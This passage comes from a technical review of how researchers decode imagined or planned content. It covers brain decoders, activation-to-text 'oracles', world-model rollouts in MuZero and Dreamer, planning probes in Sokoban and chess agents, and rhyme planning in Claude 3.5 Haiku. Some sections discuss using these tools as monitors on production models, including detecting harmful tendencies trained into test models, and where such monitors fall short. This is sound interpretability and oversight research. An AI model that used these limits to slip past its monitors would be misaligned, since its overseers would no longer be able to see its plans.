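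A dispute over another decoder shows why such checks matter. In 2024, Koide-Majima and colleagues reported 75.6% pairwise identification for imagined natural images, compared with 50.4% when they ran iCNN on the same data. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the study scored each method with its own measure of similarity, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reanalysed the study and raised concerns about its methods, which Zhang and colleagues say included selective reporting of runs and circular evaluation.

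Training on imagined content doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *AVID*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned nine people for a total of about 67 hours while they listened to spoken descriptions with their eyes closed and imagined what they heard. Shen, Li and colleagues then trained four picture decoders on the recorded brain activity. For descriptions of natural scenes, the best decoder's pictures matched the correct description better than a different one about 70% of the time (chance was 50%).

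The decoders recovered much less from simple descriptions that specified particular details. Depending on the decoder, the reconstruction showed the right colour 30% to 36% of the time (chance was about 26%), the right position 24% to 35% of the time (chance was 20%), and the right object or character only 2% to 3% of the time (chance was about 1%). One decoder still scored 0.96 out of 1 on a standard measure of structural similarity, although the pixels in its reconstructions did not correlate positively with those in the source pictures. Shen and colleagues suggest that the large plain backgrounds inflated the score.

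It is unclear how much of this failure is due to the decoders. Only about 5% of the brain locations they used were in early visual cortex, so the input may have lacked much of the fine detail. The source pictures were also only a stand-in for what people imagined, although that is a weaker explanation when the description names the colour.

### Describing activations in words

AI researchers have built similar tools that describe a neural network's activations in free text. They feed activations from one language model into a second one, which they have trained to answer questions such as "What is the model about to do?" Like the picture generator, the second model can produce something plausible even if the activations contain nothing relevant. Its answer will still be fluent, and the question may suggest what to write.

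Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced one such method in *LatentQA*. They gave a model an instruction, such as to answer in a certain style, followed by an ordinary message. They recorded the model's activations and trained a second model to use them to answer questions about how the first would behave. The activations at the words of the instruction nearly reveal the answer, so in some training examples they supplied only the activations at later words. Those still contain some information about the instruction, because a language model combines each word with the ones before it.

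Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) call models trained in this way activation oracles, and their paper *Activation Oracles* tested how far the training carries over. They applied the oracles to models that had gained new biographical knowledge or harmful tendencies from further training. The oracles could recover some of this information even when it did not appear in the input text, although they had never been trained on activations from a modified model. More varied training data improved the results, much as it did in Shirakawa and colleagues' simulations. On four practical tasks, the best oracles did at least as well as earlier methods of examining a model's activations.

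This is encouraging for reading content that is absent from the input. However, the researchers knew the right answers because they had put the information into the models. That information was also stored knowledge, which may be represented differently from a plan or an imagined scene.

Other tests have found that the second model supplies much of the answer. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceron Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that such methods could succeed on benchmarks from earlier work without any access to the first model's activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the second model's knowledge instead of the first's. Facts newly trained into the first model are a better test, because a second model that never learned them is unlikely to guess them. A harmful tendency is easier to guess, especially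 if the question hints at it.

The null-signal control would work here too. A researcher could ask the same question about activations from an unrelated prompt and about activations from a similar prompt that differs only in the detail of interest. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the question or the second model's general knowledge.

Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that this approach is proving workable and is becoming the basis for monitors that the company runs on its production models. But the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

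## Decoding the predicted futures of learned world models

Researchers can check a world model's prediction in a way they can't check an imagined picture, because the predicted moment usually arrives. They can then give the model the actual scene and compare two internal states for the same moment, one caused by an observation and one produced by prediction alone. (The method needs actions that a system really takes, or that a simulator can replay, so it doesn't settle strict counterfactuals.)

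### Two latents for the same moment

The world models in this section work on latents, which are short lists of numbers that summarise a scene. An encoder turns an observation into a latent. A transition network takes a latent and an action and returns the latent expected one step later. A decoder turns a latent into a picture or into physical quantities such as positions. To predict further ahead, the model feeds the transition network its own output:

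anchored latent: z(t) = encoder(observation at time t)

rollout latents: ẑ(t+1) = transition(z(t), action), then ẑ(t+2) = transition(ẑ(t+1), next action), and so on

An anchored latent always comes from an actual observation. A rollout latent comes from the model running its own predictions forward without new observations.

Nothing so far forces the two latents for a given moment to resemble each other. Many developers therefore add a training term that penalises the distance between them:

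consistency term = average of ‖ẑ(t+k) − z(t+k)‖²

Here k is the number of steps since the last observation. If this term is small, a decoder trained on anchored latents should also work on rollout latents, because it receives nearly the same numbers. A linear decoder's readings of two latents can't differ by more than the distance between the latents times the length (norm) of its weight vector. In the cup example, that length is 1, so if an anchored latent gives a reading of +2, every rollout latent less than 2 units away from it gives a positive reading.

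Dreamer, a family of world models used to control simulated robots, represents part of its latent state as a probability distribution. Training penalises the difference between the distribution predicted before a new image arrives and the one inferred afterwards. Penalties of this kind often cover only the next step, and small errors build up, so the guarantee that predicted states match inferred ones weakens with each step.

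The squared distance also favors averaged predictions when the future is uncertain. If a cup is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest expected penalty lies halfway between the latents for the two outcomes, and that point may not correspond to any real scene. Dreamer can avoid this by sampling from its distribution, so that each rollout follows one outcome.

DeepMind trained its game-playing system MuZero without a consistency term. Its latents only had to predict rewards, good moves and the value of a position, meaning how well the game is likely to go from there. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained small versions on simple control tasks, including one in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They computed the latents of a successful run twice, once by encoding every observation and once by encoding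 only the first and rolling the model forward with the same actions. The rollouts ended up in a completely different region of the latent space from the encoded observations.

The rollouts were still useful. All the agents kept solving the task when they could see the car only once every ten steps. This makes sense because MuZero's move and value networks learn from rollout latents during training. In the terms used for the brain studies, the rollout latents seem to be an altered code that a decoder can still read if it is trained on them. De Vries and colleagues did not test how badly a decoder trained only on anchored latents would do on the rollout latents. Adding a consistency term brought the two paths much closer together. Training the model to reconstruct observations from its predicted latents also helped, though less.

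### Training the decoder on rollouts

Even with a consistency term, developers usually train a decoder on latents no more than one step away from an observation and then use it many steps later. In *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) measured how much this mismatch hurts performance. Their system forecast the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes phenomena such as unstable flame fronts. The equation is chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting state grows until the forecast is useless.

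The state of the system is a curve, recorded at 64 points. An encoder compresses it into a latent of 32 numbers, a transition network predicts later latents, and a decoder turns latents back into curves. The standard training loss has four terms. Two pull predicted latents towards anchored ones, one over a single step and the other over rollouts of 128 steps. The other two train the decoder, one on latents of the current curve and the other on latents predicted one step ahead.

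Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction adds a fifth term:

rollout term = average of ‖decoder(ẑ(t+k)) − actual curve at t+k‖²

During training, the model rolls forward for 128 steps, the decoder reads every rollout latent, and a loss penalises any difference between the decoder's output and the actual curve. This adds no parameters, so the two versions are the same size.

Shah and Shrestha scored forecasts by valid prediction time, which is how long the typical error stays below half the normal spread of the curve's values. The new term raised it from 3.87 to 6.97 time units, or from about 39 steps to about 70. Assuming that the curve never changes gives 2.4 time units. The improvement appeared in all ten configurations they had specified in advance. A separate decoder for the rollouts made the model about a quarter larger but usually produced worse results than a shared one, so extra capacity doesn't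 explain the gain.

The gain could come from better predictions or from better reading of the same predictions. To find out, the researchers measured the distance between each rollout latent and the anchored latent for the same moment, scaled so that 1 is the average distance between latents from two unrelated moments. After 3.9 time units, the distance was 0.39 with standard training and 0.33 with the new term, so the predictions themselves had improved somewhat.

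They then compared the decoded curves at equal distances. At a distance of 0.3, the error was 0.38 with standard training and 0.28 with the new term. At 0.4, the errors were 0.52 and 0.47. This suggests that the decoder had also become better at handling drifted latents. However, the new term trains the encoder and the transition network along with the decoder, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Also, equal distances in two separately trained models don't necessarily mean that their predictions are equally wrong.

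Larger latents made the mismatch worse. As the latent grew from 16 to 48 numbers, valid prediction time fell from 3.00 to 2.27 with standard training but rose from 4.20 to 5.67 with the new term. This may be because a rollout in a larger latent can drift in more directions that a standard decoder was not trained on. Shah and Shrestha treat the trend as only descriptive, since they tried just four sizes and had not planned the comparison in advance.

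The forecasting results come from one equation. In two simple control tasks, most of the new term's advantage disappeared once both versions had the same number of training updates. A predictor that worked directly on the curve, without a latent, also reached 7.00 time units. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a mismatch between training and use than of a generally better way to build world models.

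### Misread, mispredicted, or both

If a decoded future turns out to be wrong, either the decoder or the transition network may be responsible. Suppose a cup really slides 10 cm:

| Actual distance | Distance the model predicts | Decoder's reading | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10 cm | 14 cm | The decoder misread a correct prediction |
| 10 cm | 14 cm | 14 cm | The model predicted wrongly and the decoder read it correctly |
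| 10 cm | 14 cm | 17 cm | Both |
| 10 cm | 14 cm | 10 cm | Both, but the two errors cancel out |

The researcher sees only the first and third columns. Having both latents for the same moment helps, because it splits the total error into two parts that a researcher can measure:

reading of ẑ − truth = (reading of ẑ − reading of z) + (reading of z − truth)

The last bracket is the decoder's ordinary error on an anchored latent. If it is large, the decoder is poor even under the conditions it was trained for. The first bracket is the extra error that appears in the rollout. It combines error from wrong predictions with error from any change in how the model represents the same outcome, so separating the two requires further evidence.

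One robot experiment comes close to a clear case of a decoder correctly reading a wrong prediction. In *JEPA-x*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two models that predict their own future latents from camera images. LeWorldModel is a compact model that learns from images and actions alone. JEPA-x has the same design but also had access to the physical positions of objects during training. The researchers fitted a decoder for each model on encoded camera frames, and both decoders located the object about equally well on new frames, explaining 98% to 99% of the variance.

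They then gave both models the same starting image and the same recorded actions that would place an eraser on top of a block. The eraser landed on the block when decoded from JEPA-x, but on the table beside it when decoded from LeWorldModel. Over three stretches of the episode, the final position was off by an average of 1.4 cm for JEPA-x and 3.1 cm for LeWorldModel. Since the decoders were about equally good on real frames, the simplest explanation is that LeWorldModel predicted a different outcome. But this was a single episode, and LeWorldModel's rollouts may also have drifted further from the code its decoder had learned.

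The same study shows that a decoder's accuracy is weak evidence of the quality of the predictions. In a third version, the researchers trained the visual model to make the physical state easier to decode. The decoder then explained 99.1% of the variance in the object's position, up from 97.8%, but the robot's success rate stayed at about 54%, compared with 78% for JEPA-x.

In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, Kosova and Croce (2026) found a trade-off between how well a robot's state can be decoded and how slowly errors grow over a rollout. They trained two identical encoders on videos of a simulated walking robot, one to reconstruct the video and the other to predict hidden parts of it in latent form. A linear decoder explained 78% of the variance in the robot's physical state with the reconstruction encoder and 47% with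 the prediction encoder. But over long rollouts, errors grew to an average of 8 times their one-step size with the reconstruction encoder and 6.5 times with the prediction encoder. Kosova and Croce also decoded some rollouts into pictures, but they caution against comparing the pictures directly, because they trained the reconstruction model's decoder together with its encoder and added the prediction model's decoder afterwards.

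### Comparing the latents directly

A researcher can also skip the decoder and check how well the rollout latents match the anchored ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call this latent rollout consistency. A score of 100% means the rollout latents match exactly, and 0% means they match no better than the average latent would. They tested LeWorldModel, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which are world models for control that learn from images. In a task where a moving cart has to swing a pole upright, the scores after ten steps were 97% for LeWorldModel, 64% for DreamerV3 and 30% for TD-MPC2.

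DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 nevertheless controlled the cart well, and LeWorldModel did not. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model's rollouts are accurate. A low consistency score is also ambiguous, because the score falls both when a model predicts a different outcome and when it represents the right outcome differently.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also fitted decoders on anchored latents and applied them to rollouts. The decoded angle of the pole diverged from the real one within 30 steps in all three models. Part of the error was present at the start, because the decoders usually read positions well from anchored latents but velocities less accurately. A single image doesn't show how fast something is moving. If the encoder gets the pole's speed wrong, even a perfect transition network will predict the wrong angle. Supplying the true speeds at the start raised TD-MPC2's ten-step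 consistency from 30% to 81% but didn't help DreamerV3.

Some evidence suggests that decoders fitted on anchored latents remain useful on rollouts. LeWorldModel normally chooses actions by comparing the last latent of each rollout with the latent of the goal. When the researchers instead decoded every rollout latent into physical quantities and compared those with the goal, the model earned more reward. The second method also used the whole rollout and let the researchers choose which quantities mattered, which may explain some of the gain. But it is unlikely to have worked if the quantities decoded from rollouts had been meaningless.

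### Plausible futures that don't happen

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that rollouts in Dreamer's type of model can go wrong without their latents looking unusual. They trained this type of model on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk or a cheetah-like one run, and rolled it forward for 50 steps. They then ran the same actions in the simulator to see what would really have happened.

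Disagreement among five extra networks, each trained to predict the next latent, measured how unfamiliar a state was. The networks tend to agree in situations like those in the training data and disagree elsewhere. In rollouts from unusual states, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the level of ordinary rollouts, so it gave less warning even as the error in the robot's predicted body position kept growing.

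Berger and colleagues attribute this to the transition network, which they say pulls rollouts towards regions of the latent space that were common in training. In a two-dimensional projection, rollouts from unusual states joined the main streams of movement. By contrast, a model that predicted body positions directly, without a latent, became visibly unstable. The researchers call this part of their evidence qualitative because it relies on inspecting projections of selected rollouts.

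Such drift keeps the rollouts near states that a decoder trained on anchored latents has learned to read, so the decoder may read them correctly even though they represent a scene that won't happen. The decoder might show a cheetah running smoothly when the same actions would really make it stumble. The model also overestimated the reward it would receive, perhaps because the robot was doing well in most of the familiar regions.

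Berger and colleagues used two decoders, one for images and one for body positions. In the example rollouts, the two largely agreed even after the prediction had departed from reality. This is evidence that the decoders were reading a wrong prediction correctly, since two faulty readings would be less likely to match. But both decoders had learned from the same anchored latents, so they could share a mistake.

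### What MuZero's latents decode to

MuZero is a harder case because its training doesn't require it to represent the whole board or screen. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained versions with an added decoder for Go on a small board, Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder learned to reconstruct the actual observation from rollout latents up to five steps ahead, so its success within that range doesn't show that a decoder trained only on observed states would work on predicted ones.

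Beyond five steps, the rollouts were longer than any the decoder had trained on. In the board games, the decoded positions stayed fairly close to the real ones, although stones became blurry by 20 steps. The Atari pictures got much worse, especially for small moving objects, but some of those failures were not caused by prediction. The Breakout decoder often missed the ball even when it read an anchored latent, so a missing ball in a rollout doesn't show whether the model had stopped representing it.

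MuZero plans by simulating many sequences of moves, some of which are impossible in the real game. In Gomoku, its search placed stones on occupied points and continued after someone had won. These states decoded into blurry boards, unlike the wrong but familiar states in *Biased Dreams*. Blur can therefore be a useful warning, but sharp decoded images can also be wrong.

A blurry board didn't mean that the latent was useless, either. Guei and colleagues continued rollouts past the end of 500 Gomoku games and found that MuZero's estimate of who had won stayed accurate for about ten more steps. The information that mattered for winning had survived, even though the decoder could no longer draw a clear board. MuZero can also tolerate some errors because its search averages the values of many predicted positions, and overestimates partly cancel underestimates. (Other game-playing agents hold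 plans in their hidden activity without running an explicit search, which raises different questions.)

### States that a planner selects

Planning makes decoding harder, because a planner searches for the predicted states that score best, including those that score well only because the model is wrong. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Mind the Gap* when they added a second level of planning to LeWorldModel. In their main task, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The upper level chooses intermediate states as subgoals, and the lower level plans the movements to reach them.

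The researchers trained a separate decoder to turn latents into pictures. They trained it first on anchored latents and then on predicted latents as well, with the actual later pictures as the right answers. On a standard measure of picture quality, where higher is better, the decoder scored 36.89 decibels on anchored latents and 33.08 on predicted ones. Pictures from predicted latents had about 2.4 times as much squared pixel error, but they still showed the block and the robot clearly. Because the decoder's training included predicted latents, the result shows that these latents are readable, but not that a decoder trained only on observed states could read them.

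The planner's subgoals are a better test, because the decoder's training included only predictions for recorded movements. The decoded subgoals were diffuse, and the robot often couldn't reach them. Errors in latent space suggest that the subgoals themselves were poor, rather than that the decoder was failing on unfamiliar latents. The first predicted subgoal had an error of 0.081 for recorded movements and 0.347 for movements the planner chose. For the second and final subgoal, the error was 0.216 for recorded movements and only 0.011 for the planner's. The planner scored plans only by how close they ended to the goal, so it had found some that ended very close to the goal according to the model but passed through useless intermediate states.

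When the researchers gave real future states to the lower level as subgoals, the robot succeeded 73% of the time on goals 50 steps away, compared with 39% for the complete planner. Restricting the search to movements similar to those in the training data produced sharper decoded subgoals and raised the planner's success rate to 49%. In this case, blur seems to have been a reasonable sign of a bad plan. These results also mean that a test on ordinary rollouts, like the one that gave 33.08 decibels, may overstate the quality of images decoded from the states a planner chooses.

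The studies differ in how far they test the step from observed to predicted states:

| Study | Latents used to train the decoder | Does it test transfer to rollouts? |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and Shrestha, standard training | Anchored, and one step ahead | Yes, beyond one step |
| Shah and Shrestha, new term | Also rollouts of up to 128 steps | No, within that range |
| Wen and colleagues | Anchored | Yes, in one decoded episode |
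| Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider | Anchored | Yes |
| Berger and colleagues | Anchored | Yes |
| Guei and colleagues | Anchored, and rollouts of up to five steps | Only from short rollouts to longer ones |
| Caselli and colleagues | Anchored and predicted | No, except for the planner's subgoals |

None of these studies trains a new decoder on the rollouts of an unchanged model, which would match the within-condition baseline in the brain experiments. Shah and Shrestha come closest, but the term they add changes the whole model.

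### When a decoder corrects the model

A new decoder trained on rollouts can learn to correct the model's regular mistakes, because the available labels record what really happened, not what the model predicted. Suppose a model always predicts that cups will slide 40% too far. A decoder trained on its rollouts will learn to divide by 1.4, so when the model predicts 14 cm, the decoder returns 10 cm (the last row of the table of errors). It gets a perfect score against the real future but misreports the model's prediction every time.

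Random mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose that the distance a cup slides varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and that the model's prediction adds an unrelated error with the same standard deviation. If training minimises the squared error, the best linear decoder halves every predicted departure from the average:

best reading = prediction × 10² / (10² + 10²) = prediction / 2

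If the model predicts that the cup will slide 8 cm further than average, the decoder returns 4 cm. Its typical error against reality is 7.1 cm, compared with 10 cm for a decoder that reports the prediction faithfully. Noisy imagined states cause the same shrinkage, but here the noise is in the prediction itself. For pictures, the equivalent is blur, because the average of several possible scenes has no sharp edges. A blurry picture from a decoder trained on rollouts might therefore reflect how often similar predictions have failed, even if this prediction is definite.

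How much a decoder can correct a model's predictions depends on whether it can tell rollout latents from anchored ones, since the same decoder usually has to read both. For example, a model might predict that a cup will slide 14 cm when it actually slides 10 cm. If this prediction produces the same latent as a cup that really slid 14 cm, the decoder must return the same number for both. With equally many examples of each, the squared error is lowest at 12 cm, so the decoder can correct the model only by misreading real observations. If the rollout latents occupy a separate region, as in the original MuZero, the decoder can return 10 cm for the prediction and 14 cm for the observation.

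Such corrections are possible in Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction, because its rollout latents drift well away from the anchored ones. At equal distance, the error fell from 0.38 to 0.28, as we would expect if the decoder had become better at reading drifted latents. But the researchers measured both errors against the actual curve, so a decoder that had learned to correct the model's predictions could produce the same improvement. Either explanation could also account for the better valid prediction time.

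A decoder can add information even though its only input is the latent. In the first example, the latent determines the true distance of 10 cm once someone knows that the model exaggerates by 40%. The decoder learned that fact from its training labels, but the rest of the system may not use it. A planner that treats the same latent as a slide of 14 cm will choose its next action based on that distance. In the second example, the decoder also relies on the average distance in its training data, which contains no information about this particular prediction.

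The correction therefore helps someone who wants the best forecast, but it can mislead someone who wants to know why a robot is about to move. Suppose the robot's model wrongly predicts that a full cup of tea will stay upright, and the decoder has learned that a spill usually follows such predictions. The decoder reports a spill, and an observer might conclude that the robot is planning to spill the tea, when its plan depends on the cup staying upright.

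Artificial models would allow a direct test. In one experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the real simulator as the transition network, added random errors to its predictions and made the latent identical to the physical state, so a researcher can know exactly what the model predicts. They did not train a decoder on these rollouts against the true future, but anyone who did could measure how far its readings had shifted from the model's prediction towards the truth.

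In a trained model, labels are safest for rollouts whose predicted and actual futures nearly match, because the same label is then right for both. Those rollouts are mostly short, and a decoder trained on anchored latents is already likely to work on them. For longer rollouts, a researcher has to choose between that decoder, which may misread the predicted latents, and a new one trained on them, which may correct the model's prediction instead of reporting it.

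## Planned moves and planned words

In a world model such as MuZero, a researcher knows which latents represent the future and how far ahead each one is. But many networks that seem to plan have no separate simulator. They take in the current situation and produce the next move or word, and any plan is mixed in with the activity that represents the present. Researchers have read such plans by training a decoder on what the network went on to do, or by finding the activity that normally accompanies a word and then looking for it before the network has written that word.

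### Routes in a box-pushing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. The agent is model-free, meaning it learned from rewards which moves to make, without a separate network for predicting their effects.

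The agent's network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and carries them over to the next move. Bush and colleagues expected the network to store any plan square by square in these numbers, so they probed each square for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each property could be up, down, left, right or never.

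The current board doesn't contain these labels, so the researchers let the agent finish each episode and then labelled every earlier moment by what happened afterwards. They trained linear probes on the agent's activity in 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the board itself. They scored both kinds by macro F1, which penalises missed cases as well as false positives and gives all five values equal weight, so a probe can't score well by always answering "never".

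The probes on the agent's activity did far better than the probes on the board. Adding the eight surrounding squares barely improved the activity probes, although it helped the board probes considerably. This suggests that the agent stores the answer for a square at that square. When the readings were drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes grew both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

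In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own agent of the same design and tested similar probes on harder levels. The probes' F1 scores were 86.4% for box direction and 72.3% for agent direction. The box probe predicted movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

To find out whether the agent uses these representations, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The researchers changed its activity at selected squares:

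new activity = old activity + probe weights for the chosen value

They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
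|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Success rates varied widely among the random vectors, but on average the probe weights worked much better in every layer. In the examples the researchers show, the agent's readable plan also changed to match the new route.

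Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, trying to change single steps in ordinary difficult levels. Interventions with the box probe changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time. The agent tended not to make pushes that would have left a box stuck, so the researchers also counted how often the intervention worked for at least one of the three alternative directions, which was 82.5% of the time. The corresponding figures for the agent-direction probe were 7.1% and 20.7%. That probe decoded the agent's future path fairly well, but its weights gave little control over that path.

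### What labels from later behaviour leave out

The researchers trained these probes on the activity that held the plan and labeled it by what the agent later did, so the probes didn't have to transfer from observed states to planned ones. In the terms used for the brain studies, this is within-condition decoding. It provides labels only for plans that the agent carries out, not for alternatives that it considers and drops.

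Suppose that in 100 similar positions the agent first plans to use an upper corridor, then switches to a lower one in 70 of them. At the moment of the first plan, the correct label is "upper" every time, but the labels from later behaviour are "lower" in 70 cases. A probe that reads the first plan perfectly would score 30%, while one that always answers "lower" would score 70%. Training therefore favours a probe that forecasts the route over one that reports the current plan, much as a decoder trained on a world model's rollouts can learn to correct its predictions. (The same probe also has to read later moments, when plan and route agree, which limits how far it can go wrong.)

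Taufeeque and colleagues excluded the first five steps of each episode from their probe data because the plan is still forming then, so their scores mostly describe settled plans. Bush and colleagues studied plans as they form by holding the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. The probes' F1 score rose over those passes, which they interpret as the plan improving. That is plausible, but some of the early errors may have been correct readings of routes that the agent then abandoned, and the F1 score can't distinguish those from misreadings.

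Plans and predictions are also hard to tell apart in Sokoban, because the effect of every push is certain. If a robot planned to put a cup on a shelf but dropped it on the way, the label for the cup's final location would be the floor.

To read an abandoned route, one of these probes must transfer from plans that the agent carried out to plans that it didn't. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, provide some evidence that this can work. They found that particular numbers at each square, which they call path channels, each directly represent movement in one direction. High activity in a "box right" channel at a square means that a box there will go right. These channels can be read without fitting a probe, although the researchers still checked their meaning against later moves.

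They then built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down, so they knew both alternatives in advance. The channels for both routes were active at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger route had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. So in this level, the abandoned route used the same channels as the chosen one. The 2024 study had found little evidence that the agent compares rival plans, though its conclusion was tentative.

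According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the earlier probes gave some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Interventions on the path channels for agent movement succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for interventions using the probe. For boxes the gap was small, 86.3% to 82.5%.

### Reading planned positions with a probe for present ones

The main experiments in these Sokoban studies don't directly test transfer. A direct test would train a probe to recognise that a box is on a square now, then apply it to squares the box will cross later. The map of channels suggests that such a probe might fail. A group of channels separate from the path channels mostly represents where the targets are, with some also representing boxes and the agent. A probe for present positions would probably rely on that group and so miss a plan held in the path channels.

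*REMI* (2025) comes closer to this test with a simulation of how an animal's brain might plan a route. The simulation contains grid cells, which respond at regularly spaced locations. A ratemap records how strongly each cell responds at each location. The researchers applied this decoder for present positions to planned ones by finding the location whose ratemap values best matched the cells' activity at each step of a planned path.

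However, the simulation has a separate planning network, attached to a grid-cell network that had already learned to track position. Training pushes the planned states towards the grid-cell pattern of the destination, so planned and tracked positions share a code largely by design. Even perfect decoding here would be weak evidence about an agent that learned to plan without such a component.

Other work on model-free agents also takes its labels from behaviour. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), researchers recorded an agent's 512 hidden numbers at each moment and trained decoders to predict from them how far away the agent had been a given number of steps earlier, or would be a given number of steps later. These decoders can show that the hidden numbers contain information about the agent's future position, but not that they represent future and present positions in the same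 way.

### Look-ahead in chess

An earlier example of look-ahead comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), a study of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally searches through many sequences of moves. The researchers used only the network that proposes moves, without the search, so it had to choose each move in a single pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve but a weaker version could not.

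Leela's network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered which move was best. They then copied the activity for one square from the altered board into the network's processing of the original, a technique called activation patching. Patching the destination square of the third move (the player's second) had a surprisingly large effect. In one layer, it reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the largest effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

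A simple probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line. The labels were the best moves for each puzzle, so they matched Leela's look-ahead only if it had followed that line. This is one reason the researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved. They acknowledge that they would struggle to show look-ahead along a different line if they didn't know which one.

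*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe's accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was low but still higher than a probe's accuracy on a random network. In 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it had represented both. As with the two Sokoban routes, the evidence for an alternative came from knowing the options in advance and intervening, not from labels of what happened next.

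*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also objects that the designers of such probes choose in advance how far ahead to look. A probe for the third move always returns a third move, even if the network hasn't computed that far ahead. The objection applies more to chess than to Sokoban, where the labels cover whatever happens in the rest of the episode.

### A rhyme before it is written

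Research on rhyming comes closer to showing transfer. Language models write one token (a word, part of a word or a mark such as a line break) at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have come up with "rabbit" before starting its line, or only on reaching the end.

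The researchers had trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce much of the model's internal computation using 30 million features. Each feature responds to a particular pattern of activity, and only a few are active at a time. Researchers name a feature by reading passages that activate it. A feature active on the word "rabbit" in many passages therefore works like a decoder for that word, although nobody trained it with labels.

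Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. A similar feature for "green", which the researchers found in another poem, also responds to the written word in various contexts, even when it is misspelled. The feature thus responds, with the same weights, to a word on the page and to a word the model has yet to write. Similarly, Wadia and colleagues found neurons that kept their tuning when people imagined objects they had seen.

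With a language model, researchers can also change the activity and observe the effect. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit" instead. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green", the probability of a different ending changed only if they did so at the line break, not at the other tokens they tried. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

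The changes also affected the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which sets up a comparison with a starving rabbit. Without these features, the model wrote a line with a different structure that ended in "habit". This is evidence of a plan, because a mere association between carrots and rabbits would not explain why the earlier words set up the rhyme.

Suppression shows that the model was relying on the activity that the features read. Injection shows that the model can use such activity when researchers put it there, but a strong enough injection might force a word into a line that the model would otherwise have improvised. The "habit" result is especially useful because it concerns an alternative that the model had not chosen. Labels from the finished poem would have recorded only "rabbit", but a feature also indicated "habit", and the model ended the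 line with that word when "rabbit" was suppressed.

This is a limited test of transfer. The transcoder learned from the model's activity on general text, which may have included moments when the model was planning a word, so its training was not restricted to observed content. The researchers also found the "rabbit" features by tracing influences back from a word that the model had already produced. They didn't report how often such features are active before a line that ends differently, or how much less accurate they are for planned words than for written ones, so we can't calculate a retention ratio.

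They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the others, or the model may not have planned them. And since a feature responds to both written and planned words, its activity alone doesn't show which kind it is reading. In this case the position gives it away, because the word "rabbit" wasn't in the text. (A word that the model holds in mind because someone told it to is harder to classify.)

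### Replications in other models

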